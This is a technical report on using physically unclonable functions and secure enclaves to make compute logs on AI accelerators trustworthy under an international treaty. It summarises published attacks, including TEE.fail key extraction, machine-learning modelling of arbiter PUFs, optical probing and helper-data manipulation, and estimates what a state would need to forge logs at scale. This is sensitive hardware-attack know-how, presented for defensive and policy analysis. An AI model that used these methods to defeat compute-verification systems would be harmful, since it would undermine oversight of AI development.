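*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Nvidia as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers." The threat model Gu and colleagues describe includes an attacker who removes the accelerator, loads different firmware or intercepts its connection to the processor, but excludes one who opens the chip's package and probes the wiring inside. Nvidia treats that attack as impractical, so its design leaves the memory inside the package unencrypted.

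Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a cloud customer whose data is on one particular accelerator, but a state with 10,000 accelerators could ruin many of them and still have others to probe.

Processor makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the operator keeps intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use the same products precisely to avoid trusting the operator, as compute logging would. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on private credentials, also notes that vendors exclude physical attacks, but concludes that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees."

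### Fixes and newer findings

The underlying fault is that the processors encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place produces the same output for as long as the key stays the same, which leaks information to anyone watching. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix this on existing processors by updating their microcode (built-in low-level instructions). Its older design for personal computers did vary the output, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to raise that to a terabyte. Sakurai adds that Intel dropped the older design partly because it was slow, and thinks it is unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

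AMD has fixed some other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a weakness that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security component. AMD said the weakness was outside its threat model but issued fixes for several product lines in December 2025.

Another attack, Fabricked, was published in 2026 and needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it lets a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge AMD attestation reports, and it succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces the flaw to a missing firmware check and announces updates. A verifier could refuse reports from machines without the update, but that wouldn't help against *TEE.fail*, which worked on machines that were already up to date.

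Gu and colleagues also found that Nvidia's own design encrypts the contents of management commands between the processor and the accelerator but leaves most of the accompanying information unencrypted, so an attacker could repeat, reorder or drop commands without any key. The researchers could not determine from public information which component of the accelerator produces the attestation report. This secrecy is itself a problem for a treaty. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) says the biggest obstacle to using trusted execution environments to monitor AI is the difficulty of auditing the hardware.

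Most proposed responses to *TEE.fail* accept that someone with physical access can steal the key, and try to establish who has that access. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identification number. The verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation. The manufacturer's certificates tie a stolen key to the processor it came from, so a key extracted from a processor outside the data centre cannot pass for one from a processor inside it. The check adds about five milliseconds.

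Intel's own version was not yet available when the Ritual employee's post appeared, but Sakurai, writing in September 2026, describes it as part of Intel's attestation software. AMD offers cloud companies a similar way to show that a machine is theirs. According to the post, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could operate a machine or began to do so.

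These schemes work when the verifier trusts the organisation that holds the machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the machines. Under a treaty, the state under suspicion would be the one vouching for the building, so its certificate would show only that the chips were in a place where that state could attack them.

An independent body could issue the certificates instead. In a project called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that specific processors are under a given provider's control. They have to do this for each processor, which does not scale, according to the post. Treaty inspectors could apply the same idea at a factory or during visits to a data centre. They would still need a way to tell whether anyone had tampered with the hardware between visits, since the owner could carry out a 15-minute attack in that time.

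## Does a physically unclonable function remove the secret?

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a chip use a key without storing one. The chip measures tiny manufacturing differences between its transistors and calculates the key from them whenever it needs to sign something. Engineers call the PUF's input a challenge and its output a response.

The two best-known silicon PUFs are the SRAM PUF, which produces a key, and the arbiter PUF, which answers a verifier's challenges directly. *Physically Unclonable Functions* (Maes, 2012) compared both on 192 test chips.

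### A key from memory cells

SRAM, or static random-access memory, is the fast memory inside processors. Each cell contains two small circuits called inverters, which push each other towards opposite values, so the cell always settles at 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell holds no data, and the stronger inverter determines where it settles. Designers intend the two inverters to be identical, but manufacturing leaves small differences. Most cells therefore start at the same value every time, and that value varies randomly from cell to cell. An SRAM PUF has only one challenge, which is to switch it on, and its response is the resulting pattern of 0s and 1s.

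Maes found that the patterns of two different chips differed in just under half of their cells, about as much as two series of coin tosses would. Two readings from the same chip differed in about 5.5% of cells, because some cells have such evenly matched inverters that electrical noise determines their value. That difference is small enough that the chip can still be recognised, but a reading can't be used directly as a key, because a key with even one wrong bit is useless.

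The chip corrects the errors with helper data, extra information that it prepares once and can then store openly. Here is how this works for a group of five cells:

1. At the factory, the cells start up as 10110.
2. The chip picks a random code word. In the simplest code, a code word is one bit repeated five times, so the only choices are 00000 and 11111. Suppose it picks 11111.
3. It writes a 1 wherever the pattern and the code word differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data.
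4. Months later, noise flips the third cell and the group starts up as 10010. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011.
5. Most of these bits are 1, so the code word must have been 11111. Comparing the code word with the helper data gives back the original 10110.

The chip does this for many groups and hashes the restored pattern to get its key. For a compute log, it could use the result to generate a private key and sign entries with it. Afterwards it has to overwrite the pattern. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* that someone could otherwise read the pattern from memory.

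Anyone who sees the helper data 01001 can tell that the cells started up as either 10110 or the exact opposite, but not which. The five cells therefore still provide one unknown bit. Maes notes that helper data can be public for this reason, but that the system must prevent anyone from altering it.

### Why simple repetition is not enough

Suppose 10% of the cells start up wrong. The fivefold code fails when at least three cells in a group are wrong, which happens with probability

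$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.0086.$$

A 128-bit key needs all 128 groups to be correct. At an error rate of 0.86% per group, the chance of that is $(1-0.0086)^{128} \approx 0.33$, so the chip would fail to rebuild its key about two times in three.

Using 31 cells for each bit would reduce the failures to about one in a million, but it would require almost 4,000 cells, and the helper data could then reveal the key. According to Maes, SRAM cells are at most 94% as unpredictable as ideal coin tosses, so 31 cells contain about 29.2 bits of information that an attacker doesn't already have. The helper data for those cells can disclose up to 30 bits, so by this accounting there may be nothing left to keep secret.

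Designers therefore combine codes. Maes first repeats each bit three times, which removes most errors, and then applies a BCH code, which treats 375 bits as one block and can correct up to 21 errors in it. This takes 1,125 cells to produce a 128-bit key that fails at most once in a million attempts. The cells contain about 1,058 unknown bits and the helper data reveals 930, which leaves 128. With 1,353 cells, the failure rate falls to one in a billion. Maes estimates that 1,125 cells would take up less than a thousandth of a square millimetre, not counting the error-correction circuits.

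It also helps to know which cells are unreliable. Maes published each cell's reliability as additional helper data, so the decoder could give less weight to the doubtful ones. This left 22 unpredictable bits from 192 cells, compared with 13 bits from 264 cells in an earlier design. Another option is to skip the unreliable cells. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports that leaving out every cell that changed during four test start-ups cut errors to about 1%, and testing over 1,000 start-ups cut them to 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, an uncorrected 128-bit key would fail about once in 80 attempts.

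### Heat and age

Maes's 1,125-cell design allows for an error rate of about 7.8%. At the 10% error rate in the example above, it would fail about once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million. A manufacturer therefore has to know how high the error rate can get over a chip's whole life.

Temperature is one cause of errors. Zeinzinger and colleagues recorded the patterns of 28 microcontrollers at 25 °C and then tested them at other temperatures. The two closely related models averaged 3.9% and 4.2% errors at 25 °C, and 5.4% and 7.7% at 50 °C. The worst reading had 11.4% errors. The error rate depends on the difference between the temperature at which the factory recorded the pattern and the temperature at start-up. This could be a problem for an accelerator, which may start cold after maintenance and hot after a crash. Maes's chips did better over a wider range, with about 7.4%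 errors both at 85 °C and at around −40 °C.

Ageing adds errors more slowly. While a cell stores a value, the transistor that is switched on gradually weakens. If the cell often holds its usual start-up value, its two inverters become more evenly matched, and noise has more influence on how it starts up. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) switched 16 small circuit boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. The average error rate rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. An earlier test that used high temperature and voltage to imitate two years of ageing found a rise from 5.3% to 7.2%.

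Wang and colleagues conclude that the earlier test exaggerated the problem. They work for Intrinsic-ID, which sells SRAM PUFs, and they kept their boards at room temperature. An accelerator may run hot for three years, so the earlier figures may be the safer guide. Error correction can handle either result if the manufacturer plans for it from the start.

### A race between two signals

An arbiter PUF needs no key. Jin and van Dijk, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describe it as a chain of switches with two signals racing through it. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which either keeps the signals on their own tracks or swaps them. At the end of the chain, a circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. The designer makes the two tracks equally long, so small manufacturing differences determine which signal arrives first.

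Let $\delta_i$ be the time gap between the two signals after switch $i$. Then

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} \delta_{i-1} + a_i & \text{if the signals go straight,} \\ -\delta_{i-1} + b_i & \text{if they swap,} \end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are tiny delays that depend on how the switch came out of the factory. The response is the sign of the final gap. A chain of 64 switches accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody could record every response.

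The verifier needs access to the chip before the owner gets it, so that it can send the chip random challenges and record the responses. Later, it sends some of these challenges again, compares the answers with the record, and crosses those challenges off so that nobody can reuse them. The verifier doesn't have to correct errors, because it can accept some wrong answers. If 14% of a genuine chip's responses are wrong, the chip will get about 18 out of 128 wrong, while someone guessing will get about 64 wrong. A limit of around 36 wrong answers reliably separates the two.

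The equation is a weakness because anyone who knew the chain's 128 delays could use it to calculate the response to any challenge with 64 additions. Each response also reveals a little about the delays. The XOR arbiter PUF is meant to hide them better by sending the same challenge through several chains and outputting 1 only if an odd number of them produce a 1. An outsider sees only the combined output, not the response of each chain.

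Combining chains makes the responses noisier. If each of two chains is wrong with probability $p$, their combined answer is wrong when exactly one of them is, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. Maes measured 3.0% errors for single chains at room temperature and 5.9% for pairs, as the formula predicts. At low temperature and voltage, the error rates were 7.4% and 13.7%. By the same reasoning, combining eight chains would give about 20% errors even at room temperature. Adding chains to protect the delays therefore makes it harder for the verifier to recognise the genuine chip.

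### What counts as a secret

Neither PUF stores a key, but a hardware secret can be any information whose disclosure breaks the scheme, even if it exists in the device only briefly. The definition assumes that the attacker learns the information only after the exchange in which the device used it. A response that the chip has already sent to the verifier is not a secret, because the verifier won't accept it again. The definition also depends on the scheme, so the same number can be a secret in one and harmless in another.

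Three questions help to classify secrets:

- Is the secret digital, like a number in memory, or physical, like the speed of a wire?
- Is it always present, or only for a time?
- Does it survive when the power goes off? Some digital secrets last only as long as a signal takes to cross the chip.

Digital secrets are generally easier to steal than physical ones, permanent secrets easier than temporary ones, and secrets that survive without power easier than those that don't. A stored key has all three weaknesses because it is digital, permanent, and survives without power.

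Every secret-free device is key-free, because a stored key is itself a secret. A key-free device can still be full of other secrets, as both PUFs are:

| Device | Secret | Form | When present | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's accelerators | Stored key | Digital | Always | Remains |
| SRAM PUF | Start-up pattern | Digital | From start-up until overwritten | Disappears |
| SRAM PUF | Rebuilt key | Digital | While in use | Disappears |
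| SRAM PUF | Differences between transistors | Physical | Always | Remains |
| XOR arbiter PUF | Answers of the individual chains | Digital | For a moment, at each challenge | Disappears |
| Both arbiter PUFs | Differences that set the delays | Physical | Always | Remains |

Anyone who learned the SRAM PUF's start-up pattern could calculate the key, because the helper data and the correction method are public. One way to learn the pattern would be to measure the transistors precisely enough to simulate how the cells start up. Jin and van Dijk add that the error-correcting computation must also stay confidential. They have developed a theoretical framework for PUFs in which no digital computation has to be confidential. This framework might remove the digital secrets, but presumably not the physical ones.

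How long the rebuilt key stays in the chip depends on the design. An SRAM PUF produces its pattern only when power returns after a complete interruption, and Zeinzinger and colleagues note that an ordinary reset often doesn't cut the memory's power. In the example run, each chip signs an entry every hour for 17 days. A chip with an SRAM PUF would have to switch the PUF's cells off and on 417 times or keep the key in working memory throughout. Keeping the key would be simpler, but it would then be in the chip the whole time the owner was using the chip. Maes points out that PUFs made from latches, another kind of memory circuit, can produce their response again at any time while the chip is on.

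In an XOR arbiter PUF, one chain's hidden answer to one challenge is of little use to an attacker, but an attacker who collected thousands of them could work out that chain's delays. Doing the same for every chain would let the attacker predict every future response. A plain arbiter PUF has no hidden answers, because its only output goes straight to the verifier, but its delays must still stay secret.

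Arbiter PUFs also require a secret on the verifier's side, since anyone with the list of unused challenges and responses could impersonate the chip. Checking each chip once an hour with 128 challenges would use about 53,000 challenge-response pairs per chip over the example run, or more than 500 million for the cluster. That is only a few gigabytes of data, but the two sides of a treaty would have to keep it from each other. If an SRAM PUF generates a key pair instead, the verifier needs only the public key, which doesn't have to be secret, but the chip still contains the same secrets.

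### "No stored key" and "no secret"

These two claims are easy to confuse. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), a paper on drones, states that an attacker could read a key in memory, but that a PUF response is "not stored anywhere" and cannot be extracted as a file. It is true that the response is not stored when the chip is off. But when an SRAM PUF is on, its response is a string of bits in memory, which could be copied to a file, although the transistor differences that produce it never leave the chip. The distinction matters in practice because researchers have extracted secrets from both kinds of PUF in experiments.

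*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) claims only that PUFs are more resistant to physical extraction, because their responses don't exist when the device is off. The word "unclonable" can also mislead, because it means only that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same variations. An owner who has the key can forge a log without cloning the chip.

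Proposals to use PUFs in AI governance seem to remove only the stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* suggests using hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys to identify accelerators when checking their location. But if an owner could measure a fingerprint and imitate it, the fingerprint would be a hardware secret too. Reuel and colleagues mention PUFs as a way to show remotely that nobody has tampered with a chip. Only rarer designs, such as Complex PUFs and SIMPL systems, aim to work without any secret in the device.

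*TEE.fail* took Intel's key from a running machine. If Intel had rebuilt that key from a PUF at start-up and used it in the same way, the attack would presumably still have worked. The theft might also be harder to repair with a PUF. A manufacturer can replace a stolen stored key if the chip has somewhere to put a new one. But an SRAM PUF's pattern comes from its transistors, so an owner who knew the pattern could also calculate any later key that the chip derived from the same cells and public helper data.

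Storing no key still makes a chip harder to attack. When the power is off, no key exists in digital form, so a thief who opens a chip in a warehouse or shipping container cannot read the key from its fuses. The transistor differences remain, but the thief would have to measure them in hundreds of cells accurately enough to predict how each cell starts up. Otherwise, the thief has to attack the chip while it is running, which rules out methods that destroy it before the key appears.

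The chip also needs no protected memory for a key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that a key from a random number generator has to go into permanent memory such as fuses, while a PUF can produce the same key again at every start-up. Helper data still needs permanent storage, but that storage doesn't have to be confidential. The technology is mature. Wang and colleagues report that the chipmakers Microsemi and NXP already sell products with SRAM PUFs.

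For a treaty, the most useful advantage may be that the manufacturer doesn't have to choose the key or put it into the chip. The key is determined by variations that the manufacturer can neither predict nor control. If the chip generated its key pair internally and released only the public key and the helper data, the factory would have no list of private keys for a government to demand. The other side would still have to be sure that nobody had copied the start-up patterns while the chips were being set up.

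## How have physically unclonable functions been attacked?

Researchers have defeated both of the PUFs described above. An arbiter PUF gives a response to anyone who sends it a challenge, so an attacker can collect responses and learn to predict the rest. An SRAM PUF has only one response, which stays inside the chip, so an attacker has to read it there or infer it from signals the chip gives off. Either attack would let an owner forge a log.

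### Predicting the responses

Prediction works because an arbiter PUF is a simple device. The 128 delays in a chain of 64 switches affect the response only through 65 combinations of them, called weights. The final time gap between the two signals is

$$\Delta = w_1\Phi_1 + w_2\Phi_2 + \dots + w_{65}\Phi_{65},$$

where each $\Phi_i$ is +1 or −1 and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. Since the response is the sign of $\Delta$, finding weights that fit a set of known answers is a routine problem in statistics.

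Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, solved it for simulated chains on a PC worth less than €1,000. From 640 pairs they could predict 95% of new responses, and from 2,555 pairs 99%. They found that a chain with $k$ switches takes roughly

$$N \approx 0.5 \cdot \frac{k+1}{\varepsilon}$$

pairs to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of switches therefore only doubles the attacker's work.

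Combining several chains in an XOR arbiter PUF helps much more, because the search for weights often gets stuck on a poor fit and has to restart. With the same amount of data, adding a fifth or sixth chain multiplies the expected number of restarts by more than ten.

These first results came from simulations, which left open whether real circuits follow the equation closely enough. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, settled this with ten custom-made chips and ten FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can configure. The table shows what they needed to predict about 99% of the responses of designs with 64 switches per chain:

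| Chains | Pairs, simulated | Computing time | Pairs, real chips | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 6,500 | Under 1 second |
| 4 | 12,000 | 4 minutes | 39,000 | 1–2 minutes |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours | 78,000 | 18–39 minutes |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours | Not achieved | – |

Researchers estimated that attacking six chains on real chips would have taken about 700,000 challenge-response pairs. Noise slows the attack but doesn't stop it. When they flipped 10% of the responses in a simulated four-chain design with 128 switches, the attack still averaged 94% accuracy with 200,000 pairs.

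In compute logging, the verifier's own checks could supply this data. Suppose the verifier sends each chip 128 challenges an hour, as in the earlier example, and the owner watches the traffic. This implies that the owner would have 2,555 pairs from each chip after 20 hours, 12,000 after four days, and 3.4 million over the three years an accelerator might be in service. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists a published attack on seven chains that needed 2.4 million pairs.

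### Attacking one chain at a time

Becker showed in 2015 that prediction also works against a commercial product, an RFID tag (a small radio label) that relied on a PUF for its identity. Becker built a software copy of the tag, and the test software accepted the copy as genuine.

At the time, a large XOR arbiter PUF still looked safe. By Becker's figures, modelling all the chains together took 12,000 challenge-response pairs for four chains, 90,000 for five and 750,000 for six. If each further chain also multiplied the data needed by about eight, 16 chains would require about 8 × 10¹⁴ pairs, which would take about 25 years to collect at a million per second.

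Becker avoided this growth by using the PUF's noise. When a chip gives different answers to the same challenge, the two signals in at least one chain probably arrived at almost the same time. Unreliable answers therefore give an attacker enough information about individual chains to model each one separately. Using measurements of 500,000 challenges, Becker modelled each chain of a 16-chain design with about 99% accuracy.

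Designers had two ways to prevent the attacker from finding out which responses are unreliable. They could repeat each chain's race many times inside the chip and output the majority result, which removes most of the noise, or they could add an interface that responds to each challenge only once.

In *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023), Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues defeated both defences. They compared the answers to 17 closely related challenges instead of repeating the same one. If small changes to the challenge often change the answer, one of the races was probably close. In a noiseless simulation, they modelled each of 16 chains with 94% accuracy, using about 5.4 million pairs and an ordinary laptop. On an FPGA with nine chains, they collected 1.3 million pairs in 57 hours and modelled each chain with 96% accuracy.

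Nine models that are each right 96% of the time predict the combined answer only about 75% of the time, if their errors are independent. But at the 3% error rate Maes measured for single chains, a real nine-chain PUF would match its own recorded answers only about 79% of the time. Out of 128 challenges, the genuine chip would get about 27 wrong and the combined models about 33, so an error limit loose enough to accept the genuine chip reliably would also accept the models.

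Sayadi and colleagues also modelled all the chains of a design together, starting from the same kind of measurement. In a noise-free simulation with ten chains, this approach reached 93% accuracy, while an earlier method given the same number of pairs did no better than guessing.

### Limiting what the owner can ask

An interface could refuse related challenges as well as repeated ones. Sayadi and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because their attack also works with challenges that differ a little more. Every challenge has 2,016 such variants, so blocking them all would soon use up the supply.

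They consider it more effective to pass each challenge through a one-way function, such as a hash, before it reaches the PUF. Attackers then can't choose related inputs to the PUF, because they can't work backwards from an input to the challenge that produces it. This doesn't prevent Becker's attack, which only repeats challenges, so the chip would also have to refuse repeats. Sayadi and colleagues worry about the size of the extra circuit, since a basic RFID tag may have only 200 to 2,000 logic gates for security and a small hash function takes 865. The extra gates would hardly matter on an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors.

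Even with both measures in place, an attacker can still collect ordinary pairs. Sayadi and colleagues cite CalyPSO, a method that used a large server to model up to 20 chains from ordinary pairs. A chip could also use the verifier's public key to check a signature on each challenge, so that it answers only the verifier. This would add no secret to the chip, but the owner could still watch the exchange and might use fault injection to skip the check.

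Refusing repeated challenges also protects old keys. *On the Formal Foundations of PUFs and Related Primitives* (Rührmair, 2016) examines a scheme in which a bank and a PUF on a bank card agree on a new key for each session. Anyone who gets access to the card more than once can work out earlier session keys. Rührmair and colleagues therefore proposed erasable PUFs, which can permanently destroy individual responses. A log that used PUF responses as keys for its entries would have the same problem. Because the owner always has the chip, it could recover an old key and rewrite the matching entry, unless the verifier already held a hash of that entry.

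The most effective defence against prediction is to hash the PUF's responses before they leave the chip. One wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the chip has to correct errors first. Rührmair and colleagues concluded in 2010 that a secure hash stops prediction by anyone who can only use the chip from outside. To get the raw responses, an attacker would have to open the chip and probe its internal signals. They expected this to be easier than measuring the circuit's delays, because the signals are digital. An arbiter PUF with hashed responses therefore depends, more like an SRAM PUF, on keeping digital secrets inside the chip.

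### New designs

Designers have also tried to make the PUF itself harder to predict. The interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, feeds the response of one XOR arbiter PUF into the challenge of another. Researchers broke it in 2020, according to Fei and colleagues. Sayadi and colleagues later predicted the responses of a simulated, noise-free version, with one chain in the first part and ten in the second, with 91% accuracy. Another design, from 2020, was not broken until 2024.

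The configurable tristate PUF switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge. Fei and colleagues knew of no successful attack on it but still consider it insecure. They simulated at least a million PUFs of each type, grouped those that gave the same answer to one challenge, and checked whether the members of a group also tended to agree on new challenges. For a secure PUF, one answer should reveal nothing about the others. Every type they tested, including the tristate PUF, showed some tendency to agree. The tristate PUF's responses therefore leak information, but the test doesn't establish how many challenge-response pairs an attacker would need or whether the calculation would be feasible.

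Claims of resistance often rest on weak tests. *InterPUF* (2026) proposes a PUF for packages that contain several chips. In a test on five simulated packages, a model trained on 8,000 challenge-response pairs predicted 46.7% of new responses correctly, no better than guessing. But Rührmair and colleagues used more pairs than that against an XOR arbiter PUF with only four chains, a design that is now easy to break. The result rules out one simple attack with little data, but the test did not cover an owner who can collect millions of pairs.

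Optical PUFs replace the circuit with a block of transparent material containing randomly placed particles. A laser shines through the block, and the response comes from the pattern of light on the other side. In *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, Lachner (2021) predicted the output of a simulated optical PUF almost perfectly, and also succeeded with data from a real one. Both were compact versions in which the challenge turns parts of a fixed light source on or off. Lachner knew of no successful machine-learning attack on the original 2002 design, which moves the laser to different positions and angles.

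### Power, timing and light

An XOR arbiter PUF reveals only whether an odd number of its chains output a 1, but an attacker can estimate how many did by measuring its power use. With 16 chains, the attacker gets a number between 0 and 16 instead of a single bit. If the number is 3, for example, a correct set of weights must produce a 0 in 13 of the chains, which rules out far more wrong sets than the single bit does.

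In *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2014), Rührmair and colleagues added power or timing measurements to the usual challenge-response pairs and modelled designs with up to 16 chains and 512 switches per chain. Attacks that used those pairs alone had reached only five or six chains with up to 128 switches each.

An attacker can also measure the delays directly, using light from the chip. Transistors give off a few infrared photons when they switch, and these pass through the back of the chip. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, also from 2014, Tajik and colleagues used a laboratory detector to time these photons to within 6 picoseconds. They tested an arbiter PUF on a programmable chip made with 180-nanometre technology. The attack needed only about as many measurements as there were unknown delays, and it didn't require knowing the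 challenges or the responses. Adding more chains is a poor defence against this method, because the attacker measures each chain separately and the work grows only in proportion to the number of chains.

A designer could even out power use by adding, for each chain, a circuit that always outputs the opposite bit. Total power use would then reveal little about how many chains output a 1, although the PUF would be about twice as large. An attacker who can see light from individual transistors could still tell each chain from its added circuit.

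### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF

Prediction is useless against an SRAM PUF, but Rührmair and colleagues warned in their study of real chips that this doesn't make SRAM PUFs safer overall. An attacker who reads the cells' output once can calculate the key, while an attacker inside a hashed arbiter PUF has to read thousands of responses.

Two experiments from 2013 showed that a well-equipped laboratory can read and copy the start-up pattern. In *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov and colleagues used a laser on the back of a microcontroller to read the values in its SRAM cells. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier and colleagues used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, to alter a second chip until it gave the same response as the first.

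The copy showed that someone can duplicate a PUF's behaviour without reproducing its physical variations. Forging a log would require only the pattern, but a physical copy would matter if an inspector wanted to examine the chip in person.

An attacker can also wait for the chip to rebuild its key. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key then travels along internal wires and sits in registers, which hold the data the chip is using. They warn that an attacker could read it there with microscopic needles or with laser voltage probing, which reflects a laser off a transistor to detect whether it is switching.

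Lohrke and colleagues demonstrated the laser method in the 2016 paper *No Place to Hide*. They built a PUF-based key generator on a 60-nanometre FPGA and attacked it with equipment that chipmakers use to find faults. The PUF kept the key out of permanent memory, but they could still read secret values while the circuit was running.

One defence is to use a PUF with enough responses to produce many keys, so that the chip rarely has to rebuild the same one. Petrie and Aarne note that this doesn't work for stored data, which the chip has to decrypt with the same key each time. Log signatures might be more flexible because, by inference, a chip could use a new key every day if the verifier had recorded all the public keys in advance. A thief would then have to read a new key for every day of false entries. Petrie and Aarne also suggest building the PUF into the wall of an enclosure around the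 chip, so that reaching the wires would destroy the PUF.

Another defence is masking, which mixes secret numbers with random ones during a calculation so that power use no longer depends on the secret alone. Masking can protect error correction and signing, but presumably not the first moment after start-up, when the cells contain the pattern itself.

### Attacks through the helper data

An attacker who can change an SRAM PUF's helper data may be able to learn the key without touching the PUF. The hidden pattern can affect whether the chip still rebuilds the right key after a change, so each attempt can reveal a little about the pattern. Delvaux and Verbauwhede used this principle in *Key-Recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (2014) to recover keys from several designs based on ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose speeds differ slightly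 from chip to chip.

The owner of a logging chip would be well placed to do the same. It could restart the chip as often as it liked and check whether the key was right by verifying the signature on the next log entry against the public key. It might need only ordinary access to the memory that stores the helper data.

This weakness is easier to fix than the others. The factory could burn the helper data, or a hash of it, into the chip's fuses, and the chip could be designed not to start if the helper data it loads doesn't match the fuses. The fuses would contain nothing secret, so reading them wouldn't help the owner. The owner would have to change them or interfere with the comparison, which takes physical access to the circuit.

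### From a test chip to 10,000 accelerators

None of these experiments used an accelerator. Predicting a PUF's responses would probably work just as well on one, because it depends on the delays adding up, not on the size of the transistors. The FPGA that Sayadi and colleagues modelled is a 28-nanometre chip, far newer than the chips in some of the optical experiments. A leading-edge manufacturing process might change how noisy the PUF is, but the attacks work on both noisy and noise-free designs.

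Smaller transistors make optical attacks harder. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a close relative of the one used for the H100, an SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometres. A laser spot one micrometre wide would cover nearly 40 cells at once, so reading the start-up pattern cell by cell would be much harder than on an old microcontroller.

A small process isn't a reliable defence. In 2017, Tajik and colleagues reported in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* that they had read decrypted data from a 28-nanometre FPGA, although their laser could resolve only about one micrometre. They didn't have to thin or polish the chip, and they estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days, including the time to work out how the security circuits were arranged. They read the data as it moved through the chip, and a rebuilt key could leak the same way. The back of an accelerator's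 silicon usually faces the cooler, so an attacker could reach it by removing the cooler, but would need another way to keep the chip from overheating.

Attacking one chip makes the next one easier to attack with some methods but not others. Every PUF has its own variations, so a model or key from one chip is useless for another. But the software for predicting responses is reusable, and an owner could collect challenge-response pairs from all its chips at the same time. If the owner of the example cluster had free access to a nine-chain PUF in each accelerator, it could gather the data for all 10,000 in the 57 hours that Sayadi and colleagues needed for one, without opening any chips.

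Optical attacks are much harder to run in parallel, because each chip needs time under a microscope. The attacker would have to study the circuit's layout only once, since all chips of the same model share it. If each later chip took one day, a single laboratory would need 27 years to attack 10,000 accelerators. A state with ten laboratories could attack 1,000 of them in 100 days, enough to hide a tenth of the cluster's work. It would also have to remove those accelerators from their servers and put them back without leaving traces.

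PUFs therefore make bulk theft from the chips more expensive, as long as the owner never gets responses directly from the PUF. With arbiter PUFs, a spy could still avoid laboratory work by copying the verifier's list of unused challenges and responses for all 10,000 chips.

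## How can a device identify itself when nothing in it is secret?

If an owner copies every bit in a purely digital chip, including its program and memory, another computer can run the copy and answer every question exactly as the chip would. A digital device can therefore identify itself only if it contains a hardware secret, something an impostor doesn't know. Somebody who has measured an arbiter PUF's delays can imitate it in the same way.

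A verifier with a good clock could tell many disordered objects from a computer imitating them, even if nothing about the objects is secret, because the computer would respond more slowly. Anyone who knows a string of bits can copy it perfectly, but Rührmair points out in *Disorder-Based Security Hardware* that someone could know the position of every atom in an object and still be unable to rebuild it. Simulating the object is slow because its parts all affect one another at once, so a digital computer takes longer to calculate what the object will do than the object takes to do it.

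*SIMPL Systems* (Rührmair, 2009) proposed a device that can identify itself even though anyone may read its full description. SIMPL stands for "simulation possible, but laborious". Beckmann and Potkonjak independently described essentially the same idea in 2009 and called it a public PUF.

### The prediction game

To say exactly what such a device must withstand, Rührmair, in *SIMPL Systems as a Keyless Cryptographic and Security Primitive*, defines security through a game against an attacker. With a preparation time of one year, it goes like this:

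1. The attacker gets the device and a complete description of its internal state, including every manufacturing variation that matters. For a year, the attacker may measure the device, run calculations and build machines, including attempted copies.
2. The attacker loses access to the device.
3. The attacker receives a random challenge and must give the correct response within a time limit, $t_{\text{pred}}$.

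The device is secure for that time limit if the attacker's probability of success is at most $\varepsilon$. This depends on the attacker's equipment, so a device could be secure against a company but not against a state.

A Complex PUF is a PUF that passes this test and has a practically inexhaustible supply of challenges. A SIMPL system passes it too, but also comes with a public description and a program that anyone can use to calculate its responses slowly. Every secure SIMPL system could therefore serve as a Complex PUF. Not every Complex PUF is a SIMPL system, because some may be too complicated to simulate at all.

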